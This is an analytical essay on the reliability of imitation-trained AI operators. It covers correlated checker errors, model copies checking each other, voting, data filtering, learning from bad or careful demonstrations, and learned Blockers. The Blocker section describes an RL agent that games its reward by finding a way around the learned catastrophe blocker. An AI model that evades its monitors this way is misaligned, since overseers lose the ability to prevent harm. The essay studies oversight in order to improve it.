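Under low dependence, the checker's chance of missing an error is 1/20 + (19/20)*N*. In effect, the checker repeats the first person's error one time in 20 and otherwise fails at the usual rate, *N*. A more skilled checker therefore makes almost no difference. Even if *N* fell to one in a million, the checker would still miss 5% of the errors.

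The worksheet sets the level of dependence according to whether the same crew performs both actions, how close together the actions are in time and place, and whether there are new cues. If an administrator immediately rereads a command at the same desk, dependence is complete, so the check is not counted as reducing the risk of error. If someone from another crew checks immediately, dependence is moderate. It is low if they check much later, but the database may be gone by then.

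Each additional checker helps less than the one before. The worksheet requires at least moderate dependence for a second checker and at least high dependence for a third. With three checkers, the best possible result is 0.001 × 0.051 × 0.144 × 0.50, or about four wrong commands in a million, compared with one in a trillion if the checkers were independent.

Whaley and colleagues apply this rule only to checkers who stand over the operator's shoulder, and say dependence is likely if the two know and trust each other and the check doesn't use a form. They treat whole tasks, as opposed to steps within one, as normally independent of each other. Dependence between tasks arises when a wrong picture of the situation persists from one task to the next, and new information can correct that picture. A colleague who looks up the server's name therefore provides a better check than one who hears "I'm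 on the standby" and agrees.

Independent checks seem to be rare in practice. Human Reliability's *Checking is important for everyday life* (2024) cites a hospital study by Westbrook and colleagues in which staff did more than 90% of mandatory double checks, but only 1% of medication administrations had a truly independent one. If the other checks had moderate dependence, the independent ones would reduce the number of missed errors by only about 1%.

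Herberger and Boring (2016) note in *Human Failure Event Dependence* that dependence can also make success more likely after an error. For example, a failed step may set off an alarm that makes the operator more careful with the next step.

All these figures are conventions more than measurements. THERP documents no technical basis for the fractions and recommends revising them as data become available, but analysts still use them unchanged. The true benefit of a colleague's check could be much larger or smaller than sevenfold.

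The timing of the check also matters for an imitator. If the colleague rejects a wrong command before it runs and the log keeps only approved commands, *p* falls. If the colleague notices afterwards and reverses the damage, the log still contains the wrong command, and the imitator learns to issue such commands at the same rate.

### Copies that check each other

A company could have one copy of a model approve another copy's commands. Suppose one screen in 10,000 is misleading, and the model errs on 90% of these screens and about 0.09% of the others, or about 0.1% overall. Suppose also that the checking copy is as likely to miss an error as it would have been to make it.

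Random sampling makes the two copies' choices independent on any given screen, but not overall. When one copy errs, the other also errs about 8% of the time, which is between THERP's low and moderate levels. About one command in 12,000 is wrong and still passes the check, instead of the one in a million expected if the copies' errors were independent. The misleading screens cause only 9% of the original errors but 99% of those that pass the check.

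Shared errors can also defeat backups. Suppose three copies of the AI system each look after one of three replicas of a database, and all see the same screen. If their errors were independent, they would destroy all three replicas about once in a billion times, but with the misleading screens they do so about once in 14,000 times.

Using different models helps less than one might hope. In the test of fifteen models on Colombian law, comparing two models' answers would have exposed only about 13% of the questions on which both were wrong, because the two usually chose the same wrong option. All fifteen failed on one question in 62. If each model had been right only half the time and their errors had been independent, they would all have failed on about one in 33,000. (Some of the shared errors may have been faults in the answer key.)

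A simple program that compares the server's name with the name in the work order would probably catch wrong-server deletions better than another copy of the model would. The program can also fail, but not because a screen is confusing.

### Combining unreliable decisions

Paul Christiano, who discussed the "copycat" AI, has also proposed reliability amplification, which combines several decisions by an unreliable system into one that fails less often. He wanted it to offset the way errors accumulate in another of his proposals, which builds a stronger system out of many decisions by a weaker one. If a result depends on getting ten decisions right and each fails 1% of the time, the result fails nearly 10% of the time.

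Voting is the simplest way to do this. The system makes each decision three times and takes the majority answer. If each attempt fails independently with probability ε, the majority is wrong only if at least two attempts fail:

$$3\varepsilon^2(1-\varepsilon) + \varepsilon^3 = 3\varepsilon^2 - 2\varepsilon^3$$

If ε is 1%, the majority fails about 0.03% of the time, so the ten-decision result fails about 0.3% of the time. This takes three times the work. Taking a majority of three such majorities takes nine times the work and reduces the failure rate of each decision to about one in four million.

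Like low-temperature sampling, voting does not remove errors that most attempts share. With the misleading screens, a vote among three copies cuts the error rate from 0.001 to about 0.0001, and adding more copies does not lower it further.

Votes also have to be comparable, since three copies may each write the same good command differently, leaving no majority. Designers can avoid this by having the copies vote on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a proposed command is safe to run.

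### Taking errors out of the data

Designers can also delete errors from the log before training. Suppose a log contains ten million commands, ten of them dangerous. A detector catches nine of the ten but also flags one harmless command in 1,000, or about 10,000 in total. Deleting everything it flags removes only 0.1% of the log and lowers *p* tenfold. But a detector for wrong-server deletions will mostly flag deletions, so the imitator may lose many of its examples of correct deletions.

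The share of dangerous commands that the detector misses limits the benefit. If it misses one in ten, *p* can't fall more than tenfold, however well the imitator learns. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in ten, testers need about 30 known dangerous commands, and the detector has to catch them all. If one command in a million is dangerous, finding 30 means searching about 30 million commands and recognising the dangerous ones. That many commands represent 600 years of one administrator's work.

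Filtering out whole sessions that contain errors can also remove the examples of recovery that an imitator needs. It is better to keep the session and exclude only the wrong command from the training loss. The imitator still receives the command as part of its input history, so it learns what to do after the error without learning to make it.

### Learning from good and bad examples

Instead of discarding bad demonstrations, engineers can train a system to avoid them. Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, do this with a method called ContraDICE. Let *d* describe how often the system visits each state and takes each action there, and let *d*_G and *d*_B be the same for the good and bad demonstrations. Training looks for a policy that minimises

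$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d \,\|\, d_G) - \alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d \,\|\, d_B)$$

The first term keeps the system close to the good examples, and the second pushes it away from the bad ones. Subtracting a divergence can make an objective hard to minimise, but Hoang and colleagues prove that this one is convex in *d* when α is at most 1, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

A calculation shows the effect of the second term. With α = 0.5, and ignoring the limits that the environment puts on *d*, the ideal system takes each action with probability proportional to *d*_G²/*d*_B. Suppose administrators choose between two commands, and the wrong one makes up 0.1% of the good examples and half of the bad ones. The ideal system then uses the wrong command about one time in a million. If it makes up 99% of the bad examples instead, the rate falls to about one in 100 million.

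Hoang and colleagues tested ContraDICE on 18 datasets of simulated robot tasks. In the walking and running tasks, for example, they labelled one expert run as good and ten runs as bad, and added a large unlabelled set that included 30 more expert runs. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and a reference expert scores 100, ContraDICE averaged 94.1. The same method without the bad examples averaged 78.8, and ordinary cloning of the unlabelled set averaged 26.4. ContraDICE had the highest score on 17 of the 18 datasets.

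The bad examples in the walking and running tasks came from random or mediocre policies, so the results are evidence about competence, not rare disasters. Hoang and colleagues also assume correct labels, which they acknowledge may not be available. A company's staff can stage wrong-server deletions on a test server instead of waiting for real accidents, but these bad examples cover only the errors that somebody thought of.

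### Guessing what the person meant

Counter-BC, the method Sagheb and Losey (2025) present in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, needs no labels. They assume that a person's demonstrations all express one underlying policy, with errors caused by clumsiness. For each demonstrated action, the method considers every action within a distance Δ and trains the robot to choose confidently among them. A neural network tends to give similar outputs in similar situations, so this training favours a simple rule that passes near all the demonstrations without matching each one. With Δ at zero, the method is ordinary behavioural cloning. If Δ is too large, the robot learns a rule that is too simple for the task.

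Twenty people demonstrated three simulated tasks and air hockey, which they played by steering a robot arm. In the simulations, Counter-BC outperformed ordinary cloning by 10% at driving through an intersection and 39% at balancing a pole. In car racing the gain was 2,370%, presumably because ordinary cloning barely got the car moving. Counter-BC also did 21% better on an existing set of human demonstrations in which a robot arm picks up a can. In air hockey, robots trained with Counter-BC hit the puck significantly more often than those trained with any of the three other methods.

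Counter-BC suits errors of aim, where the right action is close to the one shown. In a command log, closeness is a poor guide to the right action, because two commands can differ by one digit and have completely different effects. Sagheb and Losey advise using a smaller Δ or another measure of distance when nearby actions mean different things. When simulated teachers acted perfectly most of the time and erred only occasionally, as people do when they slip, Counter-BC was also less consistently the best, and a method that favours the most common action sometimes beat it.

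Another problem is errors that everyone makes in the same direction. If all the players hit the puck too late, the simplest explanation of their data is a policy of hitting it late.

### Learning from carefulness

People often show what they consider dangerous by slowing down. Hanslope and Aitchison (2023), in *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events*, use this signal in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their actions. The usual difficulty is that many goals can explain the same behaviour. For example, someone avoiding a puddle may take the same path as someone avoiding a cliff edge.

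The test world is a four-by-six grid with a cliff along one edge and a goal at the end of the cliff. Moves sometimes go in a random direction. A player can choose a level of carefulness *c*, which makes the intended move succeed with probability 1 − 2^(−*c*) but carries a larger penalty as *c* rises.

In a simplified version of this world, the level of carefulness a player chooses shows how large a loss they fear. Suppose every failed move goes over the cliff, causing a loss *L*, and each level of carefulness carries a penalty *k*. Raising carefulness from *c* − 1 to *c* reduces the expected loss by *L*/2^*c*, which is worth it only if *L* is at least 2^*c* × *k*. A player who stops at level 10 must therefore think the loss is between about 1,000 and 2,000 times the penalty for one level.

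Hanslope and Aitchison gave 10,000 computer-generated runs to a method that ignores carefulness. It found the cliff but greatly underestimated the penalty for falling off. A method that accounts for carefulness recovered the penalty from only 100 computer-generated runs. It also did so from ten runs by one of the researchers, who held down a key for longer to be more careful, although the estimates varied considerably from place to place.

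The players set their carefulness explicitly, but a real system would have to infer it, perhaps from how fast people act. If an administrator pauses for a long time or checks the server's name before running a command, that could signal care. Designers could then include the inferred penalties in a quantilizer's score, which would push dangerous commands out of its top fraction.

But people's caution shows only what they believe is dangerous. An engineer who mistakenly thinks the screen shows the standby has no reason to hesitate, and staff who routinely skip a step no longer fear the consequences.

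### Blocking dangerous actions

A final option is to leave the policy unchanged and block its dangerous actions before they take effect. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested this on reinforcement learning agents playing three Atari games. For about four and a half hours, a person watched every frame and replaced any catastrophic action with a safe one. A neural network, the Blocker, then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training.

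| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | Dying on the first level | Death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame |

Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Punishing the agents without blocking their actions reduced the number of catastrophes but never eliminated them. In Pong, an agent that had mastered the game kept forgetting how bad the forbidden zone was. Its probability of entering the zone varied between one in a billion and 0.3 as training continued.

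An optimiser that gets more reward by causing a catastrophe will search for the cases that a blocker misses. In Road Runner, dying at the right moment let the agent repeat an easy level and score more points. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen. Nothing in the Blocker's training data looked like this, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight.

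Human errors contributed to the failure. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels of the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker, which reduced the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. People would probably make more such mistakes in longer sessions, since Whaley and colleagues note that performance typically drops after about half an hour of continuous monitoring.

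The catastrophes were also easy to prevent, because the overseer could always avoid them at the last moment. If an agent's fatal error comes hundreds of frames before the harm, the overseer has to understand the game well enough to recognise the error.

The human time needed is

$$C = t \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where *t* is the time a person takes to label one observation, ρ is the number of observations per catastrophe and *N*_cat is the number of catastrophes that the Blocker needs to learn from. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives about four and a half hours. An agent that already avoided catastrophes, with a ρ of 100,000, would have required about 110 days of labelling round the clock. If one command in a million is dangerous, the same formula gives about 27,000 hours, or more than 13 years of full-time work, to teach a blocker something as simple as the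 forbidden zone in Pong.

Saunders and colleagues suggested ways to reduce this time, such as involving the human only when the agent approaches danger or faces an unfamiliar situation. Later methods for asking a mentor, including those of Plaut and colleagues, let the agent act alone in familiar situations. Another suggestion was to seek out catastrophes deliberately. If testers could provoke dangerous commands on a test server until one command in 166 was dangerous, as in Pong, labelling would again take only a few hours. However, the blocker might then miss any danger that the testers had failed to provoke.
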